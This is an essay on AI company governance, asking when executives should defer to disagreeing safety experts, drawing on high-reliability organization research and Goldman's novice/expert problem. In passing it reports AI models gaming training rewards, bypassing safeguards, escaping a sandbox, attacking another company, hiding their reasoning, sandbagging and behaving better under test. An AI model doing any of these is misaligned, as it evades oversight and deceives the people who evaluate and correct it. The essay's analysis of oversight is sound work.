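# Deference to Expertise in AI Companies When Safety Experts Disagree

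## The decisions at stake and the people who claim a say

Deference to expertise is the practice of letting the person who knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. It is common in organizations that run hazardous technology and have few accidents, and some people want it, or something like it, in the companies that build advanced AI. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued that such companies should resemble nuclear power plants and busy airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. But several people inside an AI company can each reasonably claim to know most, and they may disagree about what to do.

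Suppose a company has finished training a new model. An alignment researcher, whose job is to find out whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended, has read several hundred records of its reasoning and thinks some of them hide its real reasons. She wants the launch stopped. An evaluator has run the company's tests for dangerous abilities, and no result reaches the level at which the company's rules require stronger protections. The head of product has promised the model to customers for the 14th. The chief executive is meeting with all three and has to decide whether to launch.

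All three could be right. The evaluator measured what the model can do, the researcher worries about what it may do without being asked, and the product head is right about the date.

Although the meeting is invented, the disagreement is real. Mills (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how many colleagues agree with them.

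### From training to launch

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable general-purpose models and sell access to them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and this division fits other companies well enough.

Research here mostly means training. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection (pretraining), then practises tasks by trial and error and receives a reward when it passes a test (reinforcement learning). Mills reports that reinforcement learning drives much of the recent gain in ability, but that more capable models also become better at gaming the rewards, sometimes by bypassing a safeguard when cheating earns a higher score. A training decision is a decision to start, continue, enlarge or stop this work. OpenAI's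 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. On that view, people can object before the launch meeting, which may be a rather late time to do so.

During training, researchers keep the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, but the seal can fail. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration fault and gained limited internet access, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. Stopping a running system after an alarm is an operational decision that staff have to make in minutes or hours. Whether to restart training is a training decision, which leaves more time for argument.

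Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, before a public launch or without one. ITHome notes that the risk rises at this stage because OpenAI's employees can connect a model to the wider internet, office chat, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists other differences from a public product. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request, and may let these models execute code or launch training runs. Internal use also lacks the outside users who notice when a public product misbehaves, which often leads the company to fix it.

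*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that companies might increasingly keep some models at this stage, cutting back external deployment for competitive gain. By late 2026, according to Mills, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating the same step for safety reasons. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in response.

A launch decision is a decision to give a model to users outside the company, and the release can be partial. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI planned to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before releasing it to the public, because the Trump administration had asked it to. The chief executive could therefore release a model to a few customers, keep it for staff, send it back for more training, or shelve it. A person who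 is expert on one of these options may know little about another.

### Thresholds, frameworks and system cards

The evaluator reported that no result reached the critical level. That level is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger protections become mandatory. A company defines its thresholds in a safety framework, published rules that set a model's required protections according to what it can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Under most of them, the company describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests the model, and compares the results with the description.

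OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could introduce unprecedented ones. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction.

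A threshold covers only a danger that somebody has described. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracked a danger only if it was measurable and met other criteria, and it judged that biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities qualified. It put sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance) and the undermining of safeguards on a separate list of areas where it was still working out how the harm might happen and how to test for it. An evaluator can therefore truthfully report that a model crosses no threshold while the alignment researcher's objection concerns a danger that has no threshold. Sandbagging also makes the evaluator's measurements unreliable.

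The list of dangers can change. In December 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide thresholds and wanted the first of them to prioritise monitorability (People Matters, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). Monitorability is how reliably people or other systems can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Such a threshold would come much closer to what the researcher in the meeting is worried about.

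A system card is the public document in which a company describes a model, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Companies usually publish it when they launch the model. Writing such documents is a job in itself, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, says Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. A company may never publish a card for a model it uses only internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of these models too, either in system cards or in the private periodic reports that newer rules in California, New York and the European Union require.

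### What each group knows

Alignment researchers study whether a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions, and why it sometimes does not. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni from October 2026, gives unusually concrete examples of this work. Korbak had looked for the cause of a fall in monitorability in Astra-class models. Balesni worked on alignment tests, and Wang co-led the programme for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The three claim that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". This is plausible for faults that show only in a model's reasoning, because safety researchers spend their days reading it. But the three were also defending their own position, as OpenAI had dismissed them the week before. OpenAI maintained that it dismissed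 them for violating its policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Evaluators design and run the tests whose results a company compares with its thresholds. Some are employees. Others are outsiders, whose knowledge depends on what the company lets them see. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may receive: saved copies of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with the engineers responsible. Apollo's task is to judge whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Alignment researchers ask a similar question,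 so the two jobs overlap more than they appear to in the meeting.

Security engineers know whether the sandbox holds, what a model could reach if it got out, and who might steal the model. These risks became much less theoretical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives about security and been told that the tests had to move quickly to keep the release dates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

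Training researchers chose the model's design and rewards, so they are often best placed to guess why it does something odd. They also have the most direct professional stake in the model being powerful. Their choices can settle a safety question long before anyone schedules a launch. The three dismissed OpenAI researchers, for example, say they had objected to possible new designs that could speed up progress but make the systems harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Judging that objection requires understanding both the design and the methods for monitoring it, which are different specialities.

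Product staff know the customers, the contracts and the ordinary uses of a model, including uses that no safety test anticipated. Policy and legal staff know the company's promises and the growing legal requirements it faces. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published a separate governance document to show how its practices fit California's transparency act for frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

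Executives see the competitive and financial pressures on the company. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were weighing their employees' calls for a pause against planned stock-market listings, competitive Chinese models, and the danger that an agreement between rivals might break antitrust law. These considerations bear on whether to launch a model, but they aren't evidence about whether it is safe, and many of them give executives a reason to hope that it is. Several employees told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Board members, who oversee the executives, are even further removed and learn most of what they know about a model from other people's reports.

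### Who knows, who advises, who decides

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs hazardous, complex operations with far fewer serious accidents than its conditions would suggest. Air traffic control is a standard example. Researchers have found that such organizations habitually follow the rule this section began with. In its classic form, which appears in a summary among the papers of Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, reliable systems let decisions "migrate" to the people with the expertise to make them. AHRQ, the United States agency for research on health-care quality, explains that the people closest to the work know it best and may not be the highest-ranking people in an emergency.

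An article from ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, gives the example of an important instrument breaking down in a hospital laboratory. The laboratory needs the front-line staff who understand the machine, not a senior pathologist who has never repaired one. The more urgent the situation, the more their superiors should limit themselves to removing obstacles.

In the laboratory, the same person knows, advises and decides. The technician understands the fault, tells the others what is wrong and goes ahead with the repair. In an AI company, different people tend to fill these roles. Knowing depends on evidence and skill, not on a title. An adviser is someone whose opinion the company has committed to hear. To decide, a person needs a decision right, the recognized power to approve, block or stop something.

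OpenAI separates these roles. Researchers and evaluators produce the evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior safety staff reviews it and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The alignment researcher in the meeting might belong to none of these bodies. At other companies, it can be hard to tell from outside who oversees the leadership's decisions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) could not establish which body within Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

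Advice from experts who have no right to decide can have no effect, as the two OpenAI employees who warned about security found. Experts can also threaten to leave. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders left in 2026, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work that August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Such a threat can change a decision, but its force depends on how hard the researcher is to replace, which is only loosely related to whether she is right about the model.

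For the chief executive, "defer to expertise" could mean letting the alignment researcher decide, or only hearing her out before he decides himself. Either way, someone must first decide whether she or the evaluator knows more about this particular risk. The chief executive is the only person in the room with the power to decide that, although he knows less about the risk than either of them.

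## What high-reliability research means by deference to expertise

Researchers drew much of their evidence for deference to expertise from aircraft carriers, where the practice they saw was narrower than "let the expert decide". The Navy settles beforehand who may stop which operations, and crews rehearse this for months, so nobody has to work out who the expert is during an emergency.

Political scientist Todd La Porte, psychologist Karlene Roberts and physicist Gene Rochlin began the research at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1984. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recounts how La Porte, a former Marine pilot, got them aboard two aircraft carriers. The sociologist Charles Perrow had just argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems where many parts interact in unforeseen ways and failures spread faster than people can react. The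 Berkeley group wanted to know why a few such systems seemed to avoid them. They coined the term "high-reliability organization". Kathleen Sutcliffe, a management scholar who later developed the theory, doubts that the organizations would ever have used it (PSNet, *In Conversation With… Kathleen Sutcliffe, MN, PhD*, 2017).

### From the flight deck to a principle

For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts observed and interviewed crews on the aircraft carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise, under four captains, during training and across the Pacific. They found that flight operations ran almost as if the ship had no steep hierarchy, though they had expected salutes and formal orders. Officers planned the next day's flying by arguing, in person and by telephone, and asked a superior for a ruling only on the rare occasions they got stuck. The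 researchers still thought rank essential, because officers whose places were largely settled had little to gain from hoarding information or undermining one another, and so cooperated more easily.

La Porte and Paula Consolini explained in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) how one crew could be both strict and informal. They distinguished three modes based on the group's fieldwork. In routine work, people follow rank and written procedure. When the tempo rises, those with the relevant skill direct the work, and their seniors accept it. In an emergency, the crew switches to a rehearsed response in which each person already has a role. Authority therefore shifts to the people with the relevant skill mainly in the high-tempo mode.

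*Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* (Roberts, Stout and Halpern, 1994) looks more closely at individual decisions on two nuclear-powered carriers. How the crews made decisions changed often. Men at the lowest levels could make important decisions, but decisions could also move up. The paper lists technical complexity, rare but catastrophic consequences, and accountability among the influences on who decides. The last two might move a decision up, since a captain who will have to answer for a lost aircraft has good reason to want to make the choice himself.

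Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld set out the general theory in *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999). They reinterpreted the existing studies, asking what people in these organizations do from moment to moment to keep small errors from growing. They found five habits and called the fifth "underspecification of structures", meaning that the organization deliberately leaves room for someone other than the ranking officer to decide. The Traficom summary, adapted from Weick and Sutcliffe's 2001 book, calls this habit "willingness to organize around expertise". By the book's second edition, it was called "deference to expertise".

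The new name, "deference to expertise," is easier to remember than "underspecification," but it shifts the emphasis away from the organization's structure and makes the idea sound like a matter of courtesy.

In the edition of *Managing the Unexpected* that uses the new name, Weick (2007) also distinguishes expertise from experience, since people can repeat one experience for years and learn little from it. He quotes a passage about aircraft carriers in which decisions move around the ship "in search of a person who has specific knowledge of the event". That person may have little expertise in anything else.

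### Stopping a landing

When a fighter lands on an aircraft carrier, its tailhook catches a cable, and machinery below deck, called an arresting-gear engine, absorbs the pull. The four engines are in separate compartments, and a separate team sets each one by hand for the aircraft's weight and speed. If a team sets the weight too high, the cable can tear out the hook, and if it sets the weight too low, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck.

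The crew repeats the settings in the control tower and on the platform of the landing signal officer, who guides the pilot in. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced listeners mostly wait for something that doesn't fit rather than follow the chatter.

One of them, a junior sailor, hears a weight that belongs to a different type of aircraft. He can't be sure the setting is wrong, because the landing order may have changed without his knowing, but he calls a halt anyway. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty, in the proper circumstances, to suspend flight operations immediately without asking a superior. The landing signal officer waves the pilot off, and the fighter climbs away to try again.

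The sailor's authority over the ship's main business lasts perhaps half a minute before rank takes over. He can stop the flying, but the officer in charge of the tower decides when it resumes. Superiors may later review and even criticise his decision, but they will not punish him for being wrong, and they will often congratulate him in public if he was right.

He probably didn't know the most about landings, either, but he noticed the error. The Navy can give him this power because an unnecessary halt usually wastes little more than fuel and a few minutes, whereas a missed error can destroy an aircraft and kill its crew.

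By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 of these landings, with about a million engine settings, and had no recorded setting error that lost an aircraft. Experienced personnel estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years. But the paper attributes this record to the repeated checks and to the crew's familiarity with one another's jobs, so the sailor's right to call a halt can explain only part of it.

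### Fire crews and trauma teams

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts later found authority moving in similar ways on land, in a large Californian fire department they studied for *The Incident Command System* (2001). Incident command is a hierarchy that firefighters assemble at the scene. The first officer to arrive takes charge, adds roles as the fire grows, and hands over when a more senior officer comes. Decisions could pass informally to whoever had the relevant knowledge, without changing who formally reported to whom. If the plan was failing, commanders could also pull everyone back and start again.

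*Dynamic Delegation* (2006), by Katherine Klein and colleagues, draws on interviews and observation in a trauma centre's resuscitation unit. A senior surgeon would let a junior doctor lead the treatment, take over if the patient got worse or the junior doctor struggled, and later hand the lead back.

This study often appears alongside the carrier research, but control moves in nearly the opposite direction. The surgeon hands control to a junior doctor who knows less, partly so that the junior doctor can learn, and takes it back when the danger rises. The surgeon has both the higher rank and the greater expertise, so nobody has to choose between the two. On both the trauma team and the flight deck, everyone knows who may take control and accepts the change within seconds.

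### Six conditions

Weick's main example is a partial failure. In May 2000 a crew lit a controlled burn at Cerro Grande in New Mexico to clear undergrowth that might feed a larger fire. The burn escaped, destroyed 235 homes and caused a billion dollars in damage. This case and the carrier studies help show what deference depends on. None of the researchers sets out a formal argument, but their reasoning seems to need six premises.

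1. The people involved want the same outcome. Carrier officers defend their own units' interests all day, but all of them lose if an aircraft goes over the side. At Cerro Grande, the burn crew wanted fresh firefighters before the fire escaped, while the dispatch office held that it could release them only afterwards. The two sides then negotiated over who would pay, as the fire grew. When goals differ like this, each side can be expert in its own business and the expertise does not settle whose business comes first.

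2. People can recognize the problem, or at least notice that something is wrong. Otherwise they call nobody, or they call the wrong person. When debris struck the space shuttle Columbia 82 seconds into its launch in 2003, NASA's top managers took it for a largely familiar and understood event, and the shuttle later broke up on its return. The leader of the Cerro Grande burn, Mike Powell, rated its complexity on the wrong scale, which was the one posted on the internet. The result was low to moderate. The right scale would have given moderate to high, and Powell was not qualified to direct a high-complexity burn.

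3. Colleagues know who is competent at what. A carrier relies on its chief petty officers, who have often spent many years in one speciality and whose skills are no secret. Where people lack this knowledge they tend to fall back on rank, reputation or a confident manner. Whether outsiders can test a claim to competence is a harder question, which psychologists have studied separately.

4. Feedback comes fast. On a busy day a carrier crew makes 600 to 1,000 engine settings, which at four per landing means 150 to 250 landings, and a bad judgment soon becomes obvious. Without feedback, a person who is confidently wrong can keep a good reputation for years. Robinson's twelve OpenAI launches gave him fewer outcomes to learn from than a carrier crew gets in a morning.

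5. The people have trained together for a long time. This does not require old friends, since a carrier replaces almost its whole crew every forty months or so. It requires practice at the actual work. When the Navy cut one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise. They got through it, with some allowance from the referees, but the researchers saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment. A crew that hasn't practised enough also doesn't know what normal sounds like.

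6. The hierarchy resumes afterwards. Somebody has to restart the flying, find the money and answer for the result. If temporary authority never ends, the organization has merely acquired a new boss, and if it ends without a clear successor, nobody is in charge. Weick counts shifting command among the weak points at Cerro Grande. Sutcliffe told PSNet that reliability takes a combination of top-down and bottom-up control.

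If all six conditions hold, it makes sense to let the person who knows most about the problem decide. The conditions also depend on one another. People learn who is competent largely by seeing whose judgments turn out well, so an organization that loses fast feedback will eventually stop meeting the third condition too.

A right to stop something is easier to justify than a right to decide. The sailor needs to recognize a mismatch, and his superiors need to be able to tolerate a mistaken halt, but nobody has to establish that he is the ship's best judge of landings.

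### Successful cases and weak tests

Rochlin and colleagues chose organizations that appeared to succeed. They had no comparison group of accident-prone carriers, so their work can't show whether bad carriers also let junior sailors halt flight operations. They did see some variation. A new carrier's first crew could not arrange the aircraft on deck properly, and the ship with the shortened training ran higher risks. But both cases are evidence for the importance of training, since the rules about who could stop a landing were, as far as anyone reports, the same throughout.

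Flight Safety Australia cites a fall in the number of naval aircraft destroyed in accidents, from 776 in 1954 to seven in 2015. These figures don't show how much deference to expertise contributed, because the Navy also introduced angled decks, better landing lights and radar control of approaches in the decades after the Second World War. Any of these could account for a good part of the improvement.

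A flight deck is also only a small part of a navy, and *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the original studies examined subunits that did not necessarily represent the whole organization. The 1987 article describes the same Navy that let any sailor stop a landing as a "can-do" organization, visibly reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready until the situation had become dangerous. Deference governed the landing but apparently had much less influence on whether to send the ship to sea. An AI company's launch decision seems more like the decision to send the ship.

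The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, with Dulac and other colleagues (2009), criticised both Perrow's theory and the high-reliability school. They were wary of praise for front-line decisions, because a decision can be right given everything the person making it can see and still combine with other people's decisions to cause an accident. Aircraft carriers address this by having many people watch the whole operation, so a company that copies their deference to expertise would also have to copy that monitoring.

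There is little evidence that adopting the principle makes an organization safer. Hospitals have been the keenest adopters, but they usually introduce deference alongside the other four habits and a good deal of new training, so it is hard to credit an improvement to any one of them. When the interviewer asked Sutcliffe whether she had seen a highly reliable health-care organization, she answered that any organization claiming to be highly reliable probably was not. Her answer is a sensible warning against complacency, but it leaves researchers unsure which organizations to count as having adopted the theory. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* argues that the scholarship simplifies processes that undermine its own recommendations. These problems don't show that deference fails, but an AI company adopting it would be relying on a plausible mechanism and some very good fieldwork.

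### The cockpit objection

Airlines' experience seems to contradict the idea of deferring to expertise. In March 1977, in fog at Tenerife, a KLM captain who was one of the airline's most senior instructors began his take-off without clearance while a Pan Am jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain said it was and continued, and the two jumbos collided, killing 583 people. After this and similar accidents, airlines began teaching junior crew to challenge the captain and captains to invite such challenges. This training, now called crew resource management, treats deference to the more expert pilot as a cause of accidents.

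Nobody in the cockpit could have known at the time that the engineer understood this event better than the captain, because the engineer had a doubt and the captain was certain. A defender of the principle can argue that the crew should have deferred to the engineer's grasp of the event rather than to the captain's rank and general skill. But if they had asked who knew most about flying a jumbo jet, they would have chosen the captain and still died.

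The carrier's rule would have served them better. Under that rule, if anyone notices a mismatch, the operation stops while others check. Many airlines now apply a similar rule on landing. If either pilot calls for the approach to be abandoned, the one at the controls must abandon it, even though the captain keeps the final say over the flight.

Weick raises a similar worry about the Cerro Grande fire. Paul Gleason, a renowned firefighter, took over from Powell on the Friday morning and made many good decisions that others failed to carry out. Weick thinks there is a remote possibility that the crew also deferred to him too much. If Gleason had not seen a problem, they may have assumed there was none and discounted what they saw themselves, although Gleason knew he could be wrong. Earlier, the crew had suffered because a temporary dispatcher deferred too little to Powell, who was standing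 beside the fire. When Powell asked for twenty fresh firefighters at three in the morning, the dispatcher replied that the request would have to wait until his supervisor came in at seven.

This tension has been in the theory from the start, because another of the five habits that Weick and colleagues described, a reluctance to simplify, includes being sceptical enough to double-check instead of deferring. A crew has to follow the expert and keep checking him, as the dozen listeners on a carrier do. This is harder in an office, where an expert may take a question as an insult.

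### Expertise and experts

Deference to expertise therefore differs from deference to experts as a class. A hospital that let its senior physicians decide everything would be deferring to experts, but in the earlier example of the broken laboratory instrument, the wrong person would decide. Who has the relevant knowledge depends on the specific problem rather than on job title.

The difference matters for proposals to let an AI company's safety team decide. Giving alignment researchers, as a group, the final word on launches would create a new rank, which the carrier studies do little to support directly. It might still be wise, for instance because these researchers have less to gain from a launch than the executives do. But suppose a training engineer traces the new model's strange reasoning to a fault in how the company rewarded it. Under deference to expertise, her judgment would come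 before the entire safety team's while that fault is the question, even if she wasn't originally invited to the meeting.

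## When a claim to expertise deserves deference

The training engineer in that example is fairly easy to believe, because her colleagues can correct the reward, retrain the model and see whether the strange reasoning goes away. Most claims to expertise in an AI company are harder to check, and the executive who has to act on them usually can't check them himself. Psychologists, sociologists and philosophers have proposed several tests for such claims. The tests differ mainly in whether they examine the kind of work, the person's past results, or the evidence available to a listener who doesn't understand the subject.

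### Practice, feedback and records

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuitions were very good. They expected to disagree about many things when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Nobody develops the same skill at picking shares, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

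Confidence is a poor reason to defer to someone when these conditions are not met. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing about how candidates performed there, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked his hunches by feeling their tongues. The hunches came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them. The engineer who corrects a reward and sees the strange reasoning vanish could be similarly misled, since a model that has become better at hiding its reasons may produce the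 same clean records as one that has stopped hiding them.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, looked at the task rather than the person. He found real skill among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experts did better when the problem was stable, came up repeatedly, and concerned things rather than behaviour. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some of their tasks well and others badly. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. An auditor may judge unpaid invoices well and still miss the signs of fraud. Alignment researchers study the behaviour of AI systems that change with every version, so much of their work has features that Shanteau linked to poor performance.

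Philip Tetlock collected almost 30,000 predictions from almost 300 political and economic experts and waited to see which came true. Over the long term, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. But they easily beat Berkeley undergraduates, as Jason Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, and knowing a subject well raised forecasters' confidence more than their accuracy. Forecasters can't pass this test by speaking fluently, but it only works for questions that are answered soon enough to score them.

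In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently without being able to do it. Collins is himself the standard example of interactional expertise. According to a review of the pair's later book in American Scientist, he studied gravitational-wave physicists until he could talk about their subject well enough to pass for an expert, although he couldn't run their experiments or work through the mathematics. An executive who has spent years among alignment researchers may likewise be able to follow their dispute and notice when they are talking past each other, but he could easily overrate his ability to settle it.

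### A chief executive with two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. The novice can't inspect either, so he needs indirect evidence, and Goldman lists five sources of it. In the invented launch meeting, suppose the evaluator has now read the same records as the alignment researcher and thinks the model's reasoning is merely untidy. The chief executive doesn't trust his own opinion on this, which makes him a novice in Goldman's sense.

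The chief executive can listen to the two experts argue. He won't be able to check most of their premises, but he can notice if one of them answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts that as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. If both experts learned the same methods from the same people, neither may think of the most important objection, and the chief executive will hear a lively debate that leaves it out.

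He can also ask whether other experts agree. How much this helps depends on how they came to agree, and Goldman shows why with some simple probability. Suppose the chief executive starts with even odds that the model is hiding its reasons. The researcher would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so her opinion multiplies the odds by four and brings him to 80%. A second opinion multiplies the odds again, by this ratio:

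P(second agrees | first says so, and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees | first says so, but it is false)

If an equally reliable colleague who worked independently agrees with the researcher, that multiplies the odds by another four and brings the chief executive to 94%. If a colleague would agree with the researcher equally often whether she is right or wrong, the agreement multiplies the odds by one. The chief executive should stay at 80%, even if ten more such colleagues agree. Most real colleagues fall somewhere between. If one would agree 90% of the time when the researcher is right and 60% when she is wrong, the agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and brings the chief executive to about 86%.

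A shared employer, training and social circle therefore weaken agreement among experts more than any other source of evidence. People who eat lunch together and read the same internal messages can reach a consensus without anyone rechecking the records. Goldman says a second opinion can still add something if the second person reached the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or examined the first person's reasons and seriously tried to defeat them. The chief executive can ask each supporter which of these they did, and he will probably find that some did neither.

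Credentials and other experts' appraisals, the third source, have the same problem. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, since the people who award it check that the trainee has mastered their methods and accepts their basic facts. In a small field, one professor may have taught both the researcher and the evaluator, and one manager may have hired them both. Their credentials show that both are competent by the field's current standards, but the chief executive can't use those credentials to choose between them or to judge whether the standards are any good.

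Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying. But if the researcher and the evaluator both own shares in the company, the chief executive can't use that interest to choose between them, although it may be distorting what both say. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder to spot. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually exaggerates its evidence to win funding. One could suspect safety researchers of this, since alarming results bring them staff and attention, and suspect almost everyone else in the company of understating the evidence.

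Goldman thinks the fifth source, track records, may be the best. Even a novice who doesn't understand a subject can often check an expert's answers later. Only specialists can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date can see whether they were right. The chief executive can likewise ask which faults the researcher and the evaluator each predicted in earlier models, and whether those faults appeared, if somebody wrote the predictions down. A shared employer and social circle weaken this source less than the others, because agreement among friends doesn't make a wrong prediction right. But track records cover only questions that already have answers. If the researcher has a good record on faulty rewards, the chief executive has reason to trust her on that subject, but much less reason to trust her about next year's models.

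*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman. It accepts that a novice shouldn't try to settle the technical question himself, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably give him a better justified belief. A private citizen can suspend judgment, but the chief executive can't, because whatever he does on the 14th is a decision. He can still admit that the evidence doesn't show which of his two experts is better.

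### Five judgements, graded

The same people at a company may deserve a lot of deference on one question and almost none on another. The grades below depend on how regular each problem is, how soon anyone learns the answer, and whether anyone could have built up a track record.

| Judgement | What people can learn from | Who comes closest to being expert | Deference deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sandbox alarm real? | Logs usually show within hours or days what the model reached, and many break-outs use familiar kinds of fault | Security engineers | High, though they learn little from escapes that set off no alarm |
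| Can the model complete a cyberattack? | The attack on a test system works or doesn't, and testers can repeat it | Evaluators with experience of real attacks | High if it works, moderate if it fails |
| Does it help a novice make a pathogen? | Testers can check single steps, but nobody can responsibly carry the whole attempt through | Biologists, for the separate steps | Moderate |
| Is the present model aligned? | Visible misbehaviour gives feedback, but well-hidden misbehaviour gives none | Alignment researchers, for particular faults | Low for an overall verdict, higher for a fault they can show |
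| Will a more capable successor be aligned? | There are no cases yet, and the answer may come too late to use | Nobody has a record | Very low for any confident forecast |

The second row has two grades because a success is easier to interpret than a failure. When a model breaks into a test system, the chief executive can see that it got in and barely needs an expert. When the model fails, the testers may have given it poor tools, or it may have underperformed on purpose. Pathogen tests have the same problem, and they also don't observe the final outcome. A biologist can say whether a model's instructions for one step are correct, but whether a novice would get through all the steps depends on clumsiness, persistence and luck, which biologists have no special training to predict.

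The fourth judgement requires showing that something is absent. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls this the main difference between alignment and ordinary AI research, which tries to show what a system can do. Aviation regulators also ask for evidence of absence, and aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They can set this target because they know how often aircraft parts fail and in what ways. Alignment researchers have no comparable failure rates and no complete list of ways to fail, and their systems keep changing. Unlike an aircraft, an advanced model might also behave better when it detects a test, so Navaie warns that a passed test could be a product of deception.

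Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but people can reach sound conclusions by experiment or calculation without years of feedback. The low grade in the fourth row is for a researcher's general sense of whether a model is fine. If she can make a model show a hidden fault on demand, her evidence can be excellent. A company could also improve the grade by planting hidden faults in models and scoring its researchers on whether they find them, which would supply some of the feedback their ordinary work lacks. The fifth row's grade looks harder to improve, because planted faults resemble the faults people have already thought of.

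### Can anyone be an expert on an unprecedented catastrophe?

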